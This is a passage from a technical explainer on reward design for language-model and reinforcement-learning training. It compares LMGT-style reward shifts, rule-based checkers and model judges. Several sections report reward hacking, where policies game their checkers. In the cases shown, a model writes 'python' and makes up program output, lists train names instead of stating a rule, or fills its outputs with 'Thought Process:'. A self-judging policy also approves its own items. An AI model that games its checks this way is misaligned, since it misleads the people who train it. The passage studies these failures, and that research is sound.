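1. The policy observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$. In Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, the pole might be leaning right and the policy might push the cart right.
2. The environment returns its own reward $r(s, a)$ and the next state.
3. The language model receives a description of the state and the action, often with some background knowledge about the task. It returns +1 for approval, 0 for a neutral verdict or −1 for disapproval.
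4. The training program adds this number, the *reward shift*, to the environment's reward and stores the sum.
5. The policy learns from the stored sums.

If $F(s, a)$ is the shift, the policy therefore learns from

$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + F(s, a), \qquad F(s, a) \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

Deng and colleagues allow finer scales for harder tasks. They leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged, so the method works with many algorithms.

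The language model is needed only during training. The finished policy is a small network that runs quickly and uses little compute. Deng and colleagues add that this confines the risk of false statements by the language model to the training stage. The language model can't introduce new mistakes after training, but the policy keeps what it learned from any mistaken scores.

### The theory of a constant shift

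To explain why shifts help, Deng and colleagues cite Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. Their result concerns algorithms that estimate the *value* of each action, the discounted sum of rewards that the policy can expect after taking it. If the program adds the same constant $b$ to the reward at every step, the highest achievable value of each action becomes

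$$Q^*_b(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) + \frac{b}{1 - \gamma}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $b = 1$, every value rises by 100, so the best action in each state stays the best.

The shift still affects learning, because the network that estimates the values usually starts near 0 for every action. With $b = +1$, those starting estimates are about 100 too low. The estimates for actions the policy has tried rise towards their true values, while the others stay near 0, so the policy keeps choosing actions it has already tried. With $b = -1$, the starting estimates are about 100 too high. The estimates for tried actions fall, which makes untried actions look better, so the policy explores. A constant shift has the same effect as changing the starting estimates.

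Experiments by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this account. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, a negative shift sped up learning. When a policy learned from a fixed set of recordings and couldn't explore, positive shifts helped and negative ones hurt. One algorithm explored less well with a common bonus for visiting unfamiliar states than with no bonus, because the bonus was always positive. The bonus helped once the researchers subtracted enough to make it negative.

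The formula assumes that every policy keeps collecting the shift forever. If reaching a goal ends the episode, even a constant shift can change which policy is best, because +1 per step favors delaying the end and −1 favors reaching it sooner.

LMGT's shift isn't constant. Suppose turning left is really worth 5.5 and turning right 5.0. If the language model rates the left turn as bad, which subtracts 1, and the right turn as good, which adds 1, the values become 4.5 and 6.0, provided later shifts are the same after either turn. The policy then learns to choose the worse action. More experience would correct wrong starting estimates, but it won't correct this error, because the same shifts are added every time. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of how changing shifts affect learning.

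### An approved loop

A hypothetical household robot shows how far this can go. The environment pays 10 when the robot puts a mug in the cupboard, which ends the episode. The language model gives +1 to any action that looks like sensible housework. With a discount factor of 0.99, these are the returns of four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mug away in one approved step | 10 + 1 | 11 |
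| Wipe the table forever, with approval at every step | 1 / (1 − 0.99) | 100 |
| Pick the mug up (+1) and put it down (0), forever | 1 / (1 − 0.99²) | 50.3 |
| Pick the mug up (+1) and put it down (−1), forever | (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) | 0.5 |

The best policy under the combined reward wipes the table and never puts the mug away. This can happen even if the language model makes no obvious mistake, since approving each wipe is reasonable when the model isn't given the number of earlier wipes. The last row is harmless because disapproval on the way back cancels almost all of the approval.

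The developer could prevent the loop by making the shifts small compared with the goal. At +0.05 per step, wiping the table forever is worth only 5, but the guidance is also weaker. A limit of ten steps per episode would also work, because it would cap the loop's value at 9.6, which is less than 11. The developer could also gradually reduce the shifts to zero during training. LMGT stores only the summed reward, so the program would then have to record the shifts separately to avoid learning from old ones.

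A more general protection is potential-based shaping with a language model's ratings of states as the potential, so that an agent gains nothing by going in a loop. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) does this with ratings between 0 and 1. It warns that bad outputs from a language model can change the best policy in systems without this form, such as Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward function as code. The warning also applies to LMGT, which lacks the potential-based form too. Even the potential-based form needs monitoring, and the paper treats the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged as lost once more than about 1% of the ratings are malformed or out of range.

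Language models can rate states well in at least some tasks. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) derived a reward from a language model's preferences between states in Wordle, a word-guessing game, and found that this reward correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal policy.

The advice can also go into the value estimates instead of the reward. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024), a language model lists state-action pairs and gives each a value, positive to encourage the action and zero or negative to discourage it. The policy's estimates incorporate these values, and later experience of the true reward can overwrite them. This method is closer than LMGT to the theory that Deng and colleagues cite.

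### Results on watch repair, Cart Pole and Pendulum

In the first test, the policy decides whether to repair a pocket watch of a given brand and sell it. The selling price is known, but the costs become clear only later. Deng and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed before more than 90% of its decisions were right, averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | Episodes | Seconds |
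|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo learning | 221,770 | 530 |
| Temporal-difference learning | 71,823 | 427 |
| RUDDER | 2,029 | 171 |
| Temporal-difference learning with LMGT | 417 | 114 |

RUDDER handles delayed rewards by working out which earlier actions led to them. LMGT needed 79% fewer episodes than RUDDER but only 33% less time, because each episode took about three times as long. RUDDER has no outside knowledge, so the comparison is stronger evidence that prior knowledge helps than that LMGT uses it in the best way.

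For most of the other tests, the scorer was Vicuna-30B, an open model from 2023 with 30 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter. Deng and colleagues trained policies with and without its shifts for the same number of steps, and then compared them on the environment's own reward. That last choice matters, because a policy that had merely learned to please the scorer would have done badly. These are the results when the scorer received the state as numbers (higher is better, and Pendulum scores are always negative):

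| Task | Algorithm | 1,000 steps, without | 1,000 steps, with LMGT | 10,000 steps, without | 10,000 steps, with LMGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | DQN | 9.4 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 11.9 |
| Cart Pole | PPO | 368.9 | 380.8 | 418.0 | 435.9 |
| Cart Pole | A2C | 40.7 | 78.9 | 127.0 | 127.0 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −1,747.9 | −409.7 | −107.4 | −100.9 |
| Pendulum | TD3 | −1,482.6 | −305.2 | −152.2 | −139.7 |
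| Pendulum | PPO | −1,067.0 | −1,020.0 | −1,012.5 | −803.3 |
| Pendulum | A2C | −1,251.8 | −1,239.9 | −1,219.4 | −1,220.7 |

With a third measurement after 100 steps included, LMGT did better in 19 of 21 comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The largest gains came early and had mostly disappeared by 10,000 steps, which is consistent with the scorer speeding up learning without improving the final policy. With DQN on Cart Pole, the pole fell almost immediately both with and without LMGT.

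The results are less certain than the count suggests. Each Cart Pole episode's score is a whole number, and all the averages are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each average covers only 20 test episodes. The published results for these two tasks also include no measure of how much scores varied across repeated runs.

The tasks gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the added reward by repeating actions the language model approved. In Cart Pole, the policy earns true reward for every step that the pole stays up, so the aim is to keep it up indefinitely.

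### When the scorer can't read the state

Deng and colleagues repeated the tests with screenshots. A separate model, LLaVA, interpreted each image and passed the result to Vicuna-30B. On Cart Pole and Pendulum, LMGT still raised scores in 17 of 21 comparisons, but the gains were mostly smaller, and it lowered three scores. With LMGT, PPO on Cart Pole scored 8.5 points lower after 1,000 steps, A2C on the same task scored 1.4 lower, and A2C on Pendulum scored 12.3 lower after 10,000.

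Blackjack was harder because the system had to read the cards. LMGT did better in all nine comparisons when given numbers, but when given images it did better in three, worse in five and the same in one. Deng and colleagues conclude that a policy falls back to its ordinary performance when the language model can't guide it. That would follow if a confused scorer gave neutral or random scores, but a scorer that consistently misread a king as a two would push the policy towards bad play. PPO's average reward did drop, from −0.04 to −0.14 after 10,000 steps.

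The highest Blackjack scores should also be treated with caution. With A2C, the average reward per game was 0.32 without LMGT and 0.45 with it. Even the best strategy loses slightly on average under the test environment's standard rules, so these figures probably reflect changed rules or an unrepresentative set of test games.

The prompt greatly affected the results. On Cart Pole, A2C scored 40.7 after 1,000 steps with no scorer and 42.7 with a plainly prompted one. Asking the scorer to reason step by step raised the score to 74.0, and adding task instructions and background knowledge raised it to 78.9. Giving the scorer a name, a trick some users recommend, had no effect (42.9). Worked examples helped less than plain instructions because Vicuna-30B tended to make up extensions of the examples. Without step-by-step reasoning, it often failed to use the information in the prompt and returned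 the same verdict every time. An unchanging verdict contributed almost nothing because it shifts every reward by the same amount, which is the only case the theory covers.

Larger scorers did better. On Blackjack, four versions of Vicuna-7B gave exactly the same scores as training without LMGT, which is what would happen if the model always answered 0. Vicuna-13B raised the final score from 0.32 to at most 0.36, and Vicuna-30B to 0.45. Compression made little difference at a given size. A current model would probably read states and cards more reliably than these, but the agent would still have an incentive to collect the scorer's approval.

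### Tidying a house and recommending content

Deng and colleagues also tested LMGT in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot finds five misplaced objects in a room and puts each in a suitable place. LMGT consistently beat APT, which rewards a robot for reaching unfamiliar states and uses no language model. It also beat ELLM, which rewards a robot for reaching goals that a language model suggests, when ELLM had to rely on learned descriptions of the scene. When ELLM received the true state of the room, LMGT matched it and did better in some scenes.

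The last test used SlateQ, a recommendation algorithm from Google. Items range from "chocolate", which users enjoy now and regret later, to "kale", which is duller but increases their satisfaction over time. Users are more likely to pick chocolate, so a policy that follows their immediate choices does badly in the long run.

| Episodes of training | SlateQ | SlateQ with LMGT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
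| 10 | 831.1 | 933.6 | 12.3% |
| 50 | 913.5 | 1,125.2 | 23.2% |
| 5,000 | 1,127.1 | 1,150.3 | 2.1% |

After 50 episodes, the policy trained with LMGT scored almost as high as plain SlateQ did after 5,000. Deng and colleagues describe this as an industrial application, but the users were simulated. They didn't analyse the computing cost of calling a language model at every step, so training with LMGT may not be cheaper even though it takes fewer episodes.

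### Using a language model's verdict as the whole reward

All of these tasks have a true reward, which partly corrects for the scorer's errors during training and lets researchers measure whether the policy has improved. For the homesickness story, $r(s, a)$ would be zero until the end and perhaps at the end as well, so the language model's score would be the entire reward.

Earlier work used a language model as the only source of reward. According to *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first to have a language model supply the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. In its method, the user describes the wanted behaviour or gives a few examples. The program then prompts GPT-3 to classify whether a description of a finished episode matches that behaviour, and converts the output to 1 or 0. This is an outcome reward,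 so a policy can't collect more of it by adding steps.

Kwon and colleagues tested three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, the policy accepts or rejects a proposed split of money according to a user's sense of fairness. In matrix games, two players choose actions at the same time, and the policy should reach an outcome with a property such as equality. In the third task, the policy bargains over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn or versatile. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the trained policy behaved as intended:

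| Task | Comparison method | GPT-3 as reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Matrix games | 54 | 88 | 100 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 80 | 84 |

The baseline was a small classifier trained on the same few examples, except in the matrix games, where it was GPT-3 without a description of the objective. Explanations accounted for much of the difference. With a single example in the Ultimatum Game, removing the explanation lowered the accuracy of GPT-3's labels by about 32 points.

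The negotiation results also show that accurate labels can still give a policy little to learn from. For the versatile style, the classifier was about as accurate as GPT-3, but only because most negotiations weren't versatile and it answered "no" 96% of the time. A policy trained on those labels would almost never receive a positive reward.

Kwon and colleagues chose negotiating styles that a program could check afterwards, even though style seems like an open-ended quality. "Versatile", for instance, meant never making the same proposal twice. In a pilot study without such definitions, ten people each chose a style and labelled three examples. They rated the resulting policy 3.72 out of 5 for how well it matched their chosen style, against 1.56 for a policy trained on the opposite labels. This comparison is a weak test, because the second policy had learned to do the reverse of what they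 wanted.

### Scoring each step of a text

LMGT's theory doesn't apply to GRPO, because GRPO doesn't estimate values and a constant added to every reward in a group cancels out. Adding 1 for each approved paragraph would mainly affect length, much as summing step scores led Gao and colleagues' policy to write empty steps. A robot can collect reward repeatedly by returning to the same state. A text never returns to exactly the same state, but a policy can still collect more reward by adding more approved paragraphs.

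*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) was an early attempt to give step rewards for text. A language-model critic comments on parts of a generated text and turns its comments into intermediate rewards. The tasks were controlling sentiment, avoiding toxic language and summarising, which usually have one reward score for a complete sentence or passage. Here too, the critic's rewards supplement an existing score, but for text that score is often only a proxy.

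The reasoning experiment most similar to LMGT is in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own steps. The model marks each step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The program normalises these verdicts, adds them up over the later steps and adds half of the result to the ordinary advantage. On average, accuracy with one attempt per problem rose by 1.2%, while the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell by 0.5%. *Stepwise Think-Critique* concludes that step verdicts may need better shaping. Because the same model writes the steps and the verdicts, it might learn to approve whatever it writes.

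Other methods tie the step scores to a check of the final answer. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each chunk of a solution before giving a verdict. It labels a chunk by having the policy finish the problem from just before the chunk and from just after it, then comparing the outcomes. Posterior-GRPO, a code-writing method listed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), rewards good reasoning only if the code runs correctly. The central problem in *VeriGate* (2026) is how to add step scores without losing the reliability of a verified outcome. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

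A story has no such check. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, scores each story as a whole instead of by paragraph. At every training update, a large language model scores the stories against a detailed rubric. The program then scales the quality score according to repetition, length and blank output. Scoring by paragraph would also take more calls to the judge. Eight stories of 20 paragraphs would need 160 calls instead of eight.

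A developer could still use the potential-based form by having a judge rate the unfinished story after each paragraph and rewarding the change in rating. But if rewards aren't discounted and each story gets one advantage, every rating except the final one would cancel, as happens with signed likelihood gains. Training would then be the same as with a single score from the judge at the end.

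## Judges compared with hard outcome rewards

A hard outcome reward applies the same fixed rule to every response, so a confident tone or a familiar phrase doesn't affect the score unless the rule includes it. The rule can still reject correct work, accept bad work or measure only a small part of what a user asked for.

### How fixed checks go wrong

An answer checker has to find the final answer in the response and convert it to a standard form before comparing it with the reference answer. Either step can fail. If the checker looks for a boxed answer and the policy writes "so there are 72 legs" without a box, the checker finds nothing. If it can't convert 1/2 to 0.5, it marks a correct answer wrong.

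Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one audit they cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other forms. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Wrong acceptances are much rarer in mathematics, where at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right. Exceptions include a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

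Tests for computer code more often accept bad work. If the only test of a sorting function uses the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns about checkers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed text as proof of a correct result. It proposes probing checkers for such faults before training. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a repair that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests.

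Even an error-free check can test too little. Yoon and colleagues' constraint checker passed the answer "config", which met the constraints but explained nothing. Rewarding format alone is an extreme case. In one small run with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, this raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

### The gap between good and bad responses

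Suppose a scorer gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If it passes good responses at rate $a$ and bad ones at rate $b$, the expected reward is $a$ for a good response and $b$ for a bad one, so the gap between them is

$$a - b$$

A perfect check has a gap of 1. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the gap is 0.7. In a large group where 40% of the responses are good, the expected rewards are as follows:

| | Perfect check | Noisy check |
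|---|---|---|
| Good response | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bad response | 0 | 0.2 |
| Group mean | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Good response minus mean | +0.6 | +0.42 |
| Bad response minus mean | −0.4 | −0.28 |

The noise shrinks both differences to 70% of their size but doesn't change their signs. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to 69%. If $a = b$, the reward carries no information about quality. If $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, the gap $a - b$ is −0.2 and training favours bad responses.

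The formula allows a rough comparison of a rule with a judge. On MATH500, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, a gap of 0.896. A language model checking the same kind of answer rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, a gap of 0.502.

Models can learn from a much smaller gap if the errors are random. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH500, compared with 75.85% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the gap doesn't fully predict the outcome. The type of error also matters. In a programming experiment with a gap of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct solutions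 and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 with an error-free reward.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula treats errors as unrelated to the content of a response. Suppose instead that a checker is perfect except that it passes everything that looks like computer code:

| | Ordinary working | Code-style working |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses before training | 95% | 5% |
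| Correct answers | 60% | 10% |
| Passed by the checker | 60% | 100% |

Before training, this checker passes every good response and only 10.6% of the bad ones, so the gap between their pass rates is 0.89, which looks better than the noisy check above. Training still makes code-style responses more common, because they earn an average reward of 1 and ordinary ones earn 0.6. If every response becomes code-style, accuracy falls from 57.5% to 10%.

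Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific errors to a perfect checker:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
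| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

The two words had different effects because of the text that came with them. "Certainly" usually preceded ordinary working, so rewarding it did little harm to the arithmetic. But once nearly every response contained the word, the rewards were all the same, which left the policy nothing more to learn from. The policy included "python" by writing a program and then making up its output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

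Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. It is about −0.96 for the code-style responses in the example. Among common triggers, those with a negative value led to collapse and those with a positive value led to an early plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared during training, because correct responses earned more reward before the policy could learn to use those triggers.

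A checker with a low error rate before training can therefore still lead to poor training results. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted approximate answers only on one side of the true value. It made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

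Wrong rejections are less dangerous than wrong approvals, since a policy can often learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic still improved. Judges make wrong approvals more often. In a case from Gupta and Joshi's review, a judge tended to approve phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

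### Rules and judges on exam questions

Su and colleagues report the comparison most favourable to model-based scoring. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 school mathematics questions and, separately, on 30,000 college questions from many subjects. The mathematics reference answers in their test set averaged 34 to 54 words, whereas most mathematics benchmarks use single numbers.

Their main rule gave a reward of 1 if the response contained the reference answer. The model-based scorers read the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and decided whether the answers matched. One scorer was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other was a model with seven billion parameters that had learned from 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. The reward was either the verdict itself or the probability of a positive verdict. These are the accuracies in per cent with one of their three training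 algorithms:

| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Contains the reference answer | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| 72B scorer, verdict | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| 72B scorer, probability | 62.4 | 30.6 |
| 7B scorer, verdict | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| 7B scorer, probability | 62.9 | 30.0 |

Word overlap was nearly useless, and the model-based scorers beat the better rule by about two to five points. Probabilities helped mainly on the college questions, where it is harder to tell whether two answers match.

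More training data widened the difference. In this test, both scorers gave only a pass or a fail:

| Training questions | Rule, mathematics | 7B scorer, mathematics | Rule, college | 7B scorer, college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

If the rule had only missed some correct answers, accuracy should have levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy may have fallen because the rule accepts a reference answer anywhere in the response, so a policy could raise its chances of being rewarded by mentioning several candidates.

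The evaluation is biased towards the model-based rewards, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final answers after supplying one of the rewards and serving as the teacher model for the 7B scorer. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but a policy trained on a model's verdicts may learn to exploit errors that were rare when researchers measured the agreement. This bias can't easily explain why the rule-trained policy got worse with more data, because the same model graded every version of that policy.

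### Rules and judges on competition mathematics

With short answers, the result was the opposite. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained four models on mathematics problems whose final answers a program can compare as numbers. They used either a rule or a language-model judge as the source of reward. In two further versions, a small language model called TinyV rechecked answers that the rule had rejected. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

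| Model | Before training | Rule | Judge | Rule with rechecking | Rule with rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The rule beat the judge for every model, and training with the judge left Llama below its starting level. The Llama result is especially useful because gains on Qwen2.5-Math can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards, which have a gap of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

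The last column of the table uses the noise formula to correct the training update. If the program knows both error rates, it can replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - b}{a - b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. The average reward is then 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, as with a perfect check. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues put the corrected values directly into the update.

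Their other correction, shown in the table, needs only the share of good responses that the checker rejects, here 0.1. It gives a pass a weight of 0.1 and a fail −0.9. Good responses then average a weight of 0 and bad ones −0.7, so the policy improves by moving away from bad responses. TinyV estimates the rejection rate by rechecking a random sample of rejected answers. Using TinyV's verdicts as rewards without the correction was worse than the plain rule for three of the four models.

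Cai and colleagues also simulated a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was positive in both cases (0.75 and 0.35), but uncorrected training still reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with one correction raised it to 31.2%, and with the other to 31.9%. Both corrections assume that the policy can't exploit the errors, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested them on errors like the "python" one.

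### When each kind of scorer wins

Su and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Cai and colleagues, because a rule matches short numbers reliably but misses many correct answers of a sentence or more. RLPR's comparison falls between the two. Its rule and its trained verifier model reached almost the same accuracy on mostly general questions.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that how often a reward is wrong matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Rules that compare answers mostly reject too much, and language models that write a verdict mostly accept too much, but both have exceptions. In 61.9% of cases, software tests written by a language model were defective and rejected a known-correct repair. Weak programming tests don't always lead to gaming. In one study, training with them raised the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy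 on other problems by only 0.20, because the policy hadn't learned to exploit them within 800 steps.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how training will go. Judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. Above that level, more accuracy helped little. One specialised verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker, yet it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another case, the true accuracy of a policy trained against a fine-tuned judge began to fall behind the judge's scores at about step 450.

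The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a judge can match an answer to a reference than of whether it can recognise a good story.

### A logic check that models learned to game

A model can game a deterministic check even when the check runs exactly as written. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Many different rules can be correct, so the checker tests only whether the model's answer assigns the right direction to each train.

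A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps to test whether the checker causes the behaviour, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the checker that renames the trains. With the original checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250 but the score on renamed trains levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

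Released models take the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, listed names or used an equivalent trick on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 across 1,000 tasks at its highest. Some answers disguised the list as a general rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which Helff and colleagues presume were not trained on verifiable rewards, used no shortcuts.

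The controlled experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of released models, whose training differed in many other ways. Of the three OLMo models that did have such training, two also used no shortcuts, and the third, which had more of that training, used 13.

Hard checks are easier to repair than judges in cases like this. Once researchers had identified the shortcut, renaming the trains removed its advantage completely. A judge's preference for a persuasive tone can't be tested as exactly, because persuasive writing may also be good.

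### Reference answers and multiple choice

Developers can make an open-ended task easier to check by giving the judge a reference answer. This worked for Su and colleagues' exam questions, and it also greatly improved Gunjal and colleagues' medical judge. But a good story about homesickness needn't match the reference story, so the reference can serve only as an example of quality, and the judge again has to decide what good writing is.

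*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. The policy reads a prompt with two responses, reasons about which is better and puts A or B in a box. A program compares the letter with the stored answer, so training needs no judge.

The check against the stored preference is exact, but that preference may be wrong. If 10% of the preferences are wrong at random, choosing the better response earns a reward 90% of the time and choosing the worse one earns it 10% of the time, a gap of 0.8 in average reward. Systematic errors do more harm. If the people or models who supplied the preferences tended to favour longer responses, the policy can earn reward by choosing the longer one. Guessing between the two responses also earns the reward half the time.

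This reward trains the policy to compare stories rather than write them. A policy that explains well why the sailor's story is better may still write dull stories, so the method depends on how much skill at judging carries over to writing.

### Checklists and self-verification

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) score each response with a checklist, a rubric whose items all have equal weight. They test this on prompts with constraints that a program can also check, such as length limits and required keywords, so they can compare the judge with an exact rule.

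After 500 training steps, the score of Cohere's Command R7B on IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints, had risen from 73.9% to 85.0% with gpt-oss-120b as judge and to 88.9% with the exact rule. Shorter runs of 200 steps separate errors in the checklist from errors by the judge:

| Checklist | Scorer | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True constraints | Exact rule | 87.2 |
| True constraints | gpt-oss-120b | 86.6 |
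| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | 84.0 |
| Written by the untrained policy | gpt-oss-120b | 81.0 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Untrained policy | 73.8 |

Replacing the exact rule with the strong judge lowered the score by only 0.6 points, but replacing the true constraints with DeepSeek-R1's checklist lowered it by another 2.6. A weak judge removed the benefit. These constraints are easy to state and check, so the loss would probably be greater for a criterion such as "the ending feels earned". IFEval also doesn't measure the quality of a response beyond whether it meets its constraints.

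A judge can separate satisfied from violated constraints more clearly when it checks them one at a time. When gpt-oss-20b judged whole responses, it passed 47.7% of those that satisfied every constraint and 33.8% of those that didn't, a gap of 14 percentage points. When it judged single constraints, it passed 87.3% of the satisfied ones and 28.3% of the violated ones, a gap of 59 points. These gaps measure different decisions, so they don't show how much training would improve. Giving partial credit for each satisfied constraint also has a drawback, because a response that satisfies two of three gets 0.67 even if the user cares only about the one it violates.

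In the self-verifying version, the policy also acts as the judge. This saves the memory a second model would need, but it lets the policy raise its reward by approving more items. In a run without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which is consistent with a judge that approves almost everything.

Dash and colleagues add two safeguards. They train the model to judge using examples with known labels and recent responses on which its repeated verdicts agreed. They also penalise "yes" verdicts on items from responses that failed the checklist as a whole. With eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain was real but small, and it still relied on some labels from outside the policy.

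### Combining a fixed check with a judge

A training program can also consult a judge only after a response passes a fixed check. Yoon and colleagues' judge bonuses worked like this.

Suppose each homesickness story earns 1 for meeting its length limit, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 from the judge. A story that breaks the limit earns nothing, however much the judge likes it. The judge's influence then depends on the other stories in the group:

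| | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four stories pass | 1.05, 1.06, 1.08, 1.09 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 |
| One story fails | 0, 1.05, 1.06, 1.08 | −1.73, +0.55, +0.57, +0.61 |

The check almost entirely determines the advantages when one story fails, but the judge alone determines them when all four pass. In that case, a policy that keeps to the length limit can exploit the judge almost as easily as it could without the check. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the first row would have a magnitude of at most 0.02, so the judge would have less influence, which could help or harm training.

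The opposite order, consulting a judge only after the rule rejects a response, is meant to recover correct answers that the rule missed. Gupta and Joshi cite a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for TinyV used this way, with 6% more time per step, but Cai and colleagues got mostly negative results with the same model. This order makes little sense for a story, because the judge would accept stories that broke the length limit and never assess the quality of those that met it.

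### How the scorers compare

| Scorer | What it needs | Cost | Typical error | How a policy games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A short reference answer | Very low | Rejects correct answers in another form | Guesses, or mentions several answers if the rule searches the whole response |
| Unit tests or constraint checker | Tests or checkable constraints | Low, but higher if code must run | Ignores whatever it doesn't test | Does the minimum that passes |
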